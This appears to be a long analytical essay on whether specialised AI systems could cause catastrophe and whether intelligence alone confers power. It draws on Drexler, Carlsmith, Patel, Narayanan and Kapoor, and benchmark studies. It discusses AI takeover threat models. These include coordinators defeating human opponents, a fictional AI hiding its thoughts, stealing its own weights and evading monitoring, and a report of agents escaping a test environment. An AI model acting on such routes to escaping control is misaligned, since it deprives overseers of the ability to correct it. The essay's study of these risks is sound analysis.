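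In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that specialised AI services could come to cover almost every task, including the development of new services. If a customer wanted something that no existing system could do, the development services would build a system for it. The whole collection would then have general abilities, even though the customer never dealt with a general agent.

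The argument that specialised systems could be enough is strong when applied to reorganising matter. Different companies already handle mining, refining, design and assembly, and none of them needs to understand the others' work in detail. A supply chain of specialised AI systems could presumably turn a great deal of metal into paperclips if somebody kept ordering the paperclips.

Drexler does not expect the services to develop a common aim of their own. A service with a bounded task gains nothing from effects after the task ends, so it has little reason to gather resources for the distant future. Services can also compete and criticise one another's proposals, and he thinks people could easily disrupt any collusion between them.

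He also questions the assumption that more optimisation power makes a system more dangerous. Engineers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, so neither can do the other's job. If developers try to minimise computing power, strong optimisation will tend to remove any knowledge and planning ability that a service doesn't need. For example, a very efficient translation program will never plan a route for a vehicle.

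People could also watch which services a system calls on. In Drexler's example, they would expect a system that organises food production to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help with making poisons might trigger a warning.

All of this depends on developers setting bounded tasks, penalising wasted computing power and keeping the services separate. A careless or ambitious developer might do none of these things. Drexler offers the model partly as a recommendation, and he says the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour need further study.

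### A paperclip company in five parts

Carlsmith describes how specialised systems could together pursue an aim that none of them pursues alone. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company might use one system to generate plans and another to predict how each plan would affect long-term earnings. A third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide it into tasks for further systems. Together, the four systems try to maximise earnings within the law because their designers combined them for that purpose.

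Suppose that a paperclip company runs on five specialised systems, for purchasing, design, production, legal work and security, with no human managers. The town council has decided to close the factory and is quietly preparing to do it. The steel supplier has heard a rumour and asks for payment in advance. The electricity company announces a short maintenance cut. A council lawyer requests copies of some old permits, and two strangers photograph the substation. The purchasing, production, legal and security systems each record one of these events, and the design system records none.

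If each kind of event happens in one week out of twenty, and each system raises an alarm only for events that happen less than once in a hundred weeks, no alarm goes off because no single system has seen anything very unusual.

A sixth program could detect the pattern without being any more general than the other five. If the four events were unrelated, they would all happen in the same week about once in 160,000 (20⁴) weeks, or roughly 3,000 years. A program that only multiplied probabilities would therefore raise an alarm, but it could not identify the cause. A flood could also disrupt deliveries, electricity, paperwork and visits in a single week, and the company should respond to a flood by moving its stock upstairs.

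To recognise a plan to close the factory, some part of the company would have to model the council, its likely reasons and the consequences for the whole company. It would then have to resolve conflicts between the other systems. The legal system might propose handing over the permits as a sign of good faith, while the security system proposed locking the gates. The designers could write responses in advance to threats they foresaw, such as renting a generator before a power cut, but the council could always try something they had not foreseen.

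Human managers could do this work, but the specialised systems would then depend on people for their defence. If a general AI coordinated them instead, the company could resist its opponents without human help, but its AI as a whole would be general, even though most of its parts were specialised. Carlsmith's definition of a highly capable AI system explicitly allows for one made of many smaller systems. On that reading, Yudkowsky and Bostrom would be right about the abilities the work requires, but someone might assemble those abilities from parts.

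It is less clear whether every part could be specialised. The system that predicts earnings in Carlsmith's example has only one task, but to do it well in all circumstances it would need knowledge of strikes, floods and town councils. Drexler thinks such broad knowledge need not be dangerous in itself. He imagines a translation system with extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, which helps it translate, but that does nothing except translate. The earnings predictor could be similar on its own. But if it were combined with a planner and a system that carries out the plans, its knowledge of town councils would help the company defeat those councils.

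### How general the coordinator should be

In an interview titled *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described generality as a matter of degree. He thought individual systems might gradually become able to do a wider range of tasks. The first AI able to do everything a person can do might then arrive in a world that already had many extremely capable systems, some broad and others narrow. A general machine that turned against people would have to contend with whatever specialised systems they used to defend themselves.

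The most useful degree of generality may be modest. Carlsmith, drawing on an unpublished list of Garfinkel's, gives the example of the iPhone, whose torch, camera and speakers are all worse than the best separate ones. A device built for one purpose can be better at it. Developers can also shape an AI system for a single task much more thoroughly than an employer can shape a person. If each added ability makes a system slightly worse at its main job, buyers will want developers to stop adding abilities long before the system can do everything.

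But most people carry the phone and leave the separate devices at home. Carlsmith gives similar reasons for wanting general AI. A factory with adaptable robots doesn't have to replace them whenever it changes its product, and one personal assistant is easier to deal with than separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel. Some jobs, such as running a company or designing a good railway system, provide too little data to train a specialised system directly, so developers may have to train a broad system first and then adapt it.

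Carlsmith is wary of inferring what a machine needs from how humans do the same job. Farmers have quite general skills, but automating agriculture does not require a machine with the same range of skills. He thinks such inferences have a poor record, and that people might once have expected self-driving cars to need a much greater understanding of their surroundings than they do.

Garfinkel also criticises arguments that predict what a technology will be like from the features that most of its possible designs share. He says nobody should expect airlines to fly with open windows just because most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one open. The same criticism applies to Bensinger's argument from randomly chosen plans. Even if most successful plans for an ambitious project involve seizing resources, developers and customers do not choose plans at random, and they have some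 ability to reject the ones that would harm them.

A smarter coordinator might still outperform a modest one. A Slate Star Codex review describes a hypothetical paperclip adviser, built with 2019 methods, that would study how people had obtained paperclips and suggest plans that made a human manager 10 per cent more effective. The review gives the adviser's limited usefulness as a reason to expect pressure to build a more independent agent. Carlsmith adds that as AI systems become faster, human participants will slow them down more, so companies will be tempted to remove the humans.

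Drexler replies that an organisation's leaders do not want to give up their power, and that strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to choose between options. A military commander could ask for several excellent plans that differed in their effect on the enemy, the number of civilian deaths and the reaction abroad, and then pick one. The argument is persuasive for decisions that take weeks, but less so for a cyberattack, where a commander who stops to compare plans may lose to an opponent who has let a machine decide.

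Developers have since moved some way towards general coordinators by building language-model agents that can call on narrower tools. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected, although he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a set of task-focused ones. If general models take over coordination, a group of AI services will be better able to resist people, but it will no longer be an example of specialised systems managing without a general one.

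### Weakening a society without opposing it

Specialised systems could also contribute to a catastrophe without trying to defeat anyone. Asked in 2018 about the greatest AI threat of the next ten to twenty years, Drexler named instability. AI-generated propaganda might swing elections, and an arms race between states might end in nuclear war. People might also release a skilled hacking system that did terrible damage to the world's computers, whether or not the damage served their purposes.

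Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) similarly propose, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, that AI systems already in use can be existential risk factors. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for something that might not destroy humanity's long-term potential by itself but makes such a disaster more likely, or makes people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to develop or use more destructive weapons. In the case of AI, competition between the United States and China could, for instance, discourage safety precautions, make cooperation on other dangers harder and increase the chance of armed conflict.

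Some invented figures illustrate how such effects could combine. Suppose two nuclear powers have a 2 per cent chance of a serious crisis in any year, and 5 per cent of such crises lead to nuclear war. The yearly risk of war is then 0.1 per cent. If an AI arms race doubles the chance of a crisis, and false stories spread by recommendation systems raise the chance of escalation to 7.5 per cent, the yearly risk triples to 0.3 per cent, even if no AI system controls a weapon.

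Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their proposal as a hypothesis and do not assess whether AI increases or reduces existential risk overall. They accept that AI could also help people manage the same dangers. For example, a system that quickly exposed forged videos might make a crisis less likely to escalate. They therefore show a possible route to catastrophe that does not require general AI, but they do not show how likely it is.

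Harm can come from systems that do exactly what their owners ask. Slate Star Codex describes a concern of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to be better at meeting measurable targets than vague ones. It is easy to tell whether a program has increased clicks on a website, but much harder to tell whether it has given visitors anything of value. AI could therefore strengthen organisations that pursue clicks or profits without equally helping those trying to limit the side effects.

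When people object to such a system, its owners usually defend it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a dispute in 2021 over a proposed Australian law that would have made Facebook and Google pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search service from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. The companies could put effective pressure on the government because so many people depended on their services, and this did not require their ranking software to have any information about the dispute.

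Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario extends this dependence to most of society. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems, which are narrow at first. People know this is risky, but they continue because the systems are profitable and too much relies on them. Upgrades eventually make some of the systems general. Until then, the systems keep their position because people are unwilling to do without them.

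Carlsmith thinks people would probably correct the harm done by systems that do not seek power. Such systems can use only the power they already have, and they won't try to keep it when someone intervenes, so he finds it hard to see how the damage would reach an existential scale before people noticed and contained it. This is a good objection to the idea that a single faulty system could cause a catastrophe, but it is weaker against what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls accumulative risk, as opposed to decisive risk. Harms that build up over years may damage the institutions that would have to correct them, and a public that no longer trusts any news source will struggle to agree that there is a problem.

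Garfinkel's comparison with climate change supports both sides. He argues that gradual change gives people more time to prepare and learn from small failures, but also says that people have not dealt with climate change adequately despite seeing it coming.

A catastrophe of this kind might leave no machine in control. If a weakened international system allowed a nuclear war, the war could leave the recommendation and surveillance systems that had contributed to it without electricity or owners.

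## The view that intelligence of either kind does not bring power by itself

The ranking and trading programs in these examples have only the power that their owners and users give them. Some writers think a general AI would start in much the same position. They accept that AI may become far more intelligent than people, but doubt that intelligence alone would give it control of factories, money or armies, because people own those things and decide who may use them. If they are right, whether a machine is general or specialised matters less than what people connect it to and whether they act on its advice.

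### The argument from Stalin

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead, and that by his definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

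Defining intelligence as skill with abstract ideas avoids this result, but then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He suspects extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

The objection only partly applies to Yudkowsky's definition, which takes efficiency into account. Stalin had the police, the army and the labour of a whole state, so his results are weaker evidence of his intelligence than if he had achieved them alone. But he was a cobbler's son who first had to gain control of that state. A better answer to the objection is probably that someone was bound to rule the Soviet Union. Several capable rivals wanted the position, and chance events could have given it to one of them. We can't say how much optimisation power Stalin exerted because nobody knows how much of the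 outcome was due to him.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers are making AI smarter by training it for valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks has little to do with power.

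Patel does think intelligence brings power to groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, saying in a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective form.

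*The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) gives similar cases from business history. Gutenberg became insolvent, and the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. Manidis and Roberts expect new AI models to become commodities within months, and lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the positions that intelligence must pass through before anyone can use it.

These examples compare humans with one another, which limits what they can show about AI. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, but hardly any of them are short. Intelligence could likewise matter a great deal for gaining power even if it does not distinguish one head of government from another. The gap in intelligence between an AI and any of these leaders might be much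 larger than the gaps among them.

### Thousands of copies

A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the comparison with one clever person was mistaken. The reader imagined a model a thousand times more capable than people, with goals of its own, running as thousands of copies that differed little except in what each was working on. People need leaders to bring their different abilities together, but the copies could each combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and could cooperate without anyone having to win their trust. Another reader added that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and pass on its memories.

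This is a strong reply to Patel's point about trust. Companies put a lot of effort into recruiting, paying, persuading and checking their staff, and identical copies might need much less of it. But as noted in the reply, the number of copies depends on the available computing power. Five thousand copies in a rented data centre would be a large workforce, but somebody else would hold the lease, the bank account and the electricity contract. The copies would still have to earn, borrow or steal whatever they needed from outside the data centre.

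Copies also share one another's faults. Suppose that an adviser has a one in ten chance of overlooking a trap. If ten advisers judge independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is one in ten billion. If the ten are identical copies looking at the same evidence, it is still about one in ten. An opponent who found something that fooled one copy could probably fool them all. Copies that had become different enough to avoid this might also have different aims. (The economist Joshua Gans has modelled a related difficulty, in which an AI would have to control a helper that was better than itself at gaining power.)

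If AI systems became numerous enough, the source of their power might stop mattering much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how soon AI would surpass every human expert. When they discussed future AIs that would far exceed humans in both numbers and cognitive power, they disagreed about how well those AIs would treat people.

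### Patel's forecast in November

Patel's expectations about AI changed greatly after May. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

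The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it is compatible with his argument in May about what turns ability into power. A machine could match the best lawyer, general and chief executive without having a licence, a command or a company. If the forecast is right, his automated firms are, if anything, closer, because a firm staffed by the best experts in every field would be very hard to compete with.

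But the forecast weakens one of his reasons. In May he pointed out that developers were training AI for tasks such as coding, which have little to do with power. The best experts in every field would presumably include the best negotiators, campaign managers and recruiters, whose work is largely to gain other people's trust.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is much less confident that people would keep their advantage. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that time at nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He thinks humans would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them, even if developers had trained them entirely inside a data centre. On that view, an AI would not need years of experience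 in the world to become dangerous. Yet his main recommendation is about access. He wants the leading companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

### Two targets

A computational physicist who doubts that AI will soon destroy humanity has argued that AI will probably lack the particular skills needed for conquest. People who expect disaster often argue that only a tiny fraction of possible AIs would have safe motives. The physicist replies that most possible minds would also be unable to defeat all of humanity. Eight billion human beings are generally intelligent, and none of them can conquer the world. On this view, humanity survives if developers learn to make AI with safe motives before any AI becomes able to conquer the planet.

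An AI's abilities are likely to be uneven because developers look for faults that affect its main work and may never notice the rest. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. An AI could likewise be an excellent engineer and still have absurd ideas about how governments respond to an attack, because nobody had a reason to test those ideas.

The physicist also thinks any plan to take over the world would include steps that no amount of thinking could settle in advance. For example, no intelligence could reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from their chat logs. The machine would have to experiment, which takes time and might attract attention. Yudkowsky starts from a similar difficulty but concludes that the machine would have to be general.

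In one of the physicist's invented scenarios, one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion can take over the world. Almost every rebellion would then fail, and people would tighten their controls before the next one. One commenter objected that people would then build a more capable AI. The physicist answered that takeover might become harder more quickly than AI improved. But the scenario depends on many weak AIs attacking despite poor odds. The physicist concedes that they might hold back because they know they would lose, leaving people with few warnings.

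Another critic replied that companies will, for ordinary reasons, train AI in many of the skills a takeover requires, including planning strategy, persuading people, running large organisations, controlling machinery, defending computer networks and developing new technology. Running a multinational corporation has much more in common with controlling people than playing chess has with avoiding conspiracy theories.

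Another participant answered that people also train in all these skills, yet nobody is close to the best at all of them. A single AI trying to control the world would face specialists, human and artificial, who were better than it in each field. The physicist similarly argues that the best triathlete would lose a relay to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. The critic thought AI might differ from people here, because a new general-purpose model is usually better than its predecessor at almost everything, as GPT-4 was compared with GPT-3.

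The most capable models of 2026 give some support to both sides. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls OpenAI's GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He adds that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3. So abilities can remain very uneven while even the weakest improve. The physicist's argument is most convincing for skills that nobody pays for, such as surviving a worldwide search by hostile governments. It is much less convincing for hacking, since security companies will pay for AI that can break into a network unnoticed.

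### Keeping capability apart from power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people who want to judge AI's effects should study power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool that increases what people can do.

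Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing. This growth would lead to catastrophe only if it gave AI great power and the AI then used that power against people. Yudkowsky and others who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more promising to keep capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

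Narayanan and Kapoor have a historical reason for optimism. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them, which happen at different speeds. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators slow it. For example, a model can pass a medical examination long before a hospital lets it treat patients unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025 and are expanding their ideas into a book.

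In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) writes that "intelligence is not the same as power" and points out how many obstacles their fictional AI, Sable, has to overcome. Sable has to hide its thoughts from its makers, steal its own weights and gain access to biology laboratories. People could make each of these steps harder, for instance by having cheap language models continuously review an AI's memories, emails and other output. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need few experiments, because it would run advanced simulations, extract more from existing data and use its earliest results to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save much time but doubts that it would make microscopic self-copying factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

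These defences help only if people want to keep AI from having power. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. Like the strategic adviser in Sotala's example, that AI would have authority over a huge company without outwitting anyone. This objection does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, but their optimism depends on adoption remaining slow enough for people to notice which decisions they are handing to AI.

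### Five inputs to power

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go into more detail about what a machine needs besides intelligence. Mikołaj Sienicki works at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology in Warsaw, and Krzysztof Sienicki gives an affiliation in Podkowa Leśna, a town nearby. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, with no data and no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. They express the power that a system has in practice as

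**effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)**

where c stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority and k for coordination with other systems and people. The last symbol, η, stands for the surroundings, including the institutions and controls that limit the system. They leave the function F unspecified, and they reject the idea of simply multiplying such factors together, since that would imply that a system with no autonomy could do no harm. A person who follows a chatbot's bad advice can do plenty.

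Connecting a model to a database or an outside service can greatly change what it can accomplish without changing the model itself. Authority matters too, because if an AI can make a payment instead of only recommending it, nobody has time to refuse. But formal permissions only roughly indicate a system's influence. It may have more technical access than its owners intended, and a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it provides little protection.

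A general model that answers one researcher's questions on an offline computer has far more cognitive capability than a specialised program that controls the valves at a chemical works, but the valve program could kill people within minutes. Sienicki and Sienicki agree with Sotala that a system does not need broad superiority over people to be dangerous. They also say that serious harm is much easier to explain than extinction, which requires an account of why nobody could intervene, survive or recover.

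The list is less helpful on how the factors affect one another. If the researcher's model persuaded someone to connect it to a network, as Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might, its capability would have increased its access. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some systems may acquire further resources after people start to use them, but a formula with no definite content can't be used to estimate how often this would work.

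### What would count against this view

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly agreed on values and on the facts about present-day AI. They differed in their forecasts and causal beliefs. The claim that intelligence does not bring power by itself is a causal belief, so observations could count against it.

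An AI that gained money, computing power or authority that nobody had chosen to give it, and kept them after people tried to take them back, would be strong evidence against this view. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026 meet part of this description, because they obtained access through their own skill. Contests in which a better player starts with fewer pieces also provide some evidence about whether skill can make up for a lack of resources. An AI's skill at proving theorems would not be evidence against the view, since Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect AI to become very capable.

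The success of AI companies is harder to interpret. The analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. So developers of very capable models can also acquire enormous resources, but they have done so through investors and customers, which broadly fits Dwarkesh Patel's argument. If developers kept most of the profits for many years, Manidis and Roberts would be wrong about who gains from AI. The wider view would be weakened more if companies with better models regularly defeated rivals that had more money, more customers and closer ties to government.

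Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is easier to test because it concerns speed. They expect institutions to slow the adoption of AI. That would no longer be happening if hospitals, electricity grid operators and armies let AI run important operations within a year or two of it becoming able to do so. Keeping capable AI from gaining power would then depend on people deliberately refusing to give it any.

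## Does skill in one domain carry over to others?

Much of the disagreement about specialised systems comes from different expectations about how abilities are connected. Bensinger thinks a system that can do one science already has most of what it needs for the rest, which would mean that a system strong enough to be dangerous in one field would usually be strong in many others. Drexler thinks developers could build a superb translator that would never plan a route. If so, somebody could build a dangerous specialist that was helpless outside its field.

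Abilities can go together for two reasons. Practice at one task may make a system better at another, which researchers call transfer. Or some systems may score well on everything, perhaps because their developers had more money to spend on every task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities. Only correlations caused by transfer would make it hard to build a narrow specialist on purpose.

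### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even humans are specialists. One of the four co-authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years. They think humans look general only because humans choose the tasks used to judge generality. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, which are hard for machines. Chess is easy for machines, but humans are bad at it. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player in history, is good only compared with other humans, since an ordinary computer program can beat him.

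Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AI should specialise. A system has limited computing power and memory, so whatever it uses for one task is unavailable for another. Tasks can also conflict, so that training a network on one makes it worse at another ("negative transfer"). They therefore expect that a single AI built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would do worse at each task than a specialist.

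They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose, for example, that a program sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. The sixteen possible four-digit strings form eight pairs, each with the same first three digits but a different fourth. Whatever rule the program follows, whether it looks for repeating patterns or always guesses 0, it will be right for exactly one string in each pair, or eight of the sixteen.

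But this holds only if all sixteen strings are equally likely. The clever rule does better where patterns tend to continue. Mining, programming and negotiating all take place in the same world, with the same physics and people, so a system may well learn something from one that helps with another. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at all the tasks a takeover would require.

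Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related point in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he thought that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, even though they play it badly.

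Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer to the argument about Turing machines, since a very slow computer is also a Turing machine and may be useless in practice. But the reply is weak against the point about inventing chess, which resembles Bensinger's argument from the sciences. Designing aeroplanes, writing contracts and doing physics are the kinds of ability that matter in a conflict over the planet, even if they are a tiny fraction of everything computable.

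The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and would also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills. They refuse to call such a system general, although it would easily fit the usual definition. They also accept that a single system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. The two men also largely agreed about the AI of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought it was far from human-level intelligence, although models have improved greatly since.

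The remaining disagreement is about how much different tasks have in common, which affects how much training a general system saves. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a thousand jobs takes 100 units of training, and that 90 of those units teach skills every job needs, such as language and arithmetic. A thousand separate specialists would need 100,000 units. One system that learned the shared skills once would need 90 units for those and 10 for each job, or 10,090 in all. If the jobs had nothing in common, the single system would save nothing, and conflicts between the tasks might make it perform worse than the specialists.

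### A specialist and its successor

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum essay written for a prize competition, predicts that a thousand different narrow networks would outperform one general AI given the same data and computing power. Nobody seems to have tested this at full scale. The closest test is probably a comparison that OpenAI published in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

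OpenAI trained the language model o1 by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. It then made a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers trained o1 further on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for the contest by hand. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test data, and ranked the groups to choose which programs to submit.

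The next model, o3, had much more reinforcement learning but no procedure designed for contests. OpenAI tested all three on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site:

| System | Difference from the previous row | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | (starting point) | 1673 |
| o1-ioi without the contest procedure | Extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | Hand-designed selection of answers | 2214 |
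| o3 | A later model with more reinforcement learning and no hand-designed procedure | 2724 |

The olympiad results were similar. In the live contest, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. It scored 213 out of 600, in the 49th percentile. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same submission limit, and o3 scored about 396, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. It had also learned on its own to do part of what the engineers had built by hand. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program to solve the same problem and compared the outputs.

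The later model had more training and, for the olympiad test, newer data, so this result doesn't show that general systems beat specialised ones when everything else is equal. A fair comparison would have used a specialised version of o3. Specialisation did work for o1, which gained 541 points from it, as the earlier rows of the table show. But the advantage didn't last, and a developer who had spent the same months on a better general model would have ended up with a system that was better at contest programming.

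The comparison also doesn't show that o3's programming skill came from training in other subjects, since its training presumably included plenty of programming. The following year's olympiad, in 2025, provides slightly better evidence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models without training any of them for the event, and they achieved a gold-medal score. The best of them had recently reached the same standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unchanged. One model was therefore at medal level in two subjects. But mathematics and programming are closely related, and a computer can check answers in both.

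Developers still specialise their models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra that scored 304 points without a procedure for repeatedly correcting its answers, and 502 after five rounds of that procedure. Its developers then built a model and procedure specifically for the 2026 olympiad. They call the earlier version general, although they had already trained it on contest problems. This kind of specialisation is a final step applied to a broad model, and the resulting specialist keeps much of the broad model's knowledge.

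### One common ability

Researchers have also looked for a common ability in the scores of many models at once. They mostly use factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In its simplest form, it treats each score as

**score = loading × common factor + everything specific to that test**

where the loading measures how strongly the test depends on the common factor. If one factor accounts for most of the variation that the tests share, the scores behave almost as if each model had a single level of ability.

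In language models, skill in one domain largely carries over to others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. For example, a model's score in mathematics predicts its score in programming nearly as well as one mathematics test predicts another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. According to the same paper, the benchmarks may be measuring much the same thing, which would make this result weaker evidence that skill carries over.

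*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful of these studies, with hypotheses fixed before the analysis. It covers twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, the leading factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variance. The benchmarks for professional work did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

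Zhu also tried predicting each benchmark from the other eleven. A single average score explained about 77 per cent of the variation in the professional benchmarks, and three factors explained about 81 per cent. The improvement is small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that models have strengths and weaknesses that a single score doesn't capture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly found that one dimension dominates across 39 benchmarks. It calls what is left over "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

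Models can have uneven skills even when scores on different tests are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.79, models that score two standard deviations above average on one test will average about 1.6 above on another, but individual models will typically differ from that prediction by about 0.6. In a large population, a few models will be outstanding at one thing and ordinary at another.

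A more serious problem with treating the common factor as evidence of transfer is that newer and larger models may be better at everything because their developers spent more on everything. Similarly, large cities have more hospitals and more restaurants than small ones, though neither causes the other. Zhu found that the leading factor closely followed models' release dates. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to estimate the drop reliably. Zhu also reports that in Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation remains after either adjustment, but neither can separate transfer from developers' habit of training for every popular benchmark.

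The choice of models matters even more, because all of these studies compare language models with one another. They leave out Stockfish and AlphaFold, which can't take the tests and would weaken the correlations if they were included. The studies therefore show that abilities rise together when developers build broad models, but not whether someone could deliberately build a dangerous specialist.

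### Robots that learn from other robots

Experiments that change the training data are better evidence of transfer. In 2023 a large group of robotics laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained shared control networks on them. For robots with little data of their own, a shared network succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods the individual laboratories had been using. For robots with plenty of data, a small shared network did worse than one trained on that robot alone, as the theory of negative transfer predicts. A much larger shared network made up most or all of the difference, which suggests that, at least in this case, tasks conflicted partly because the smaller network lacked capacity.

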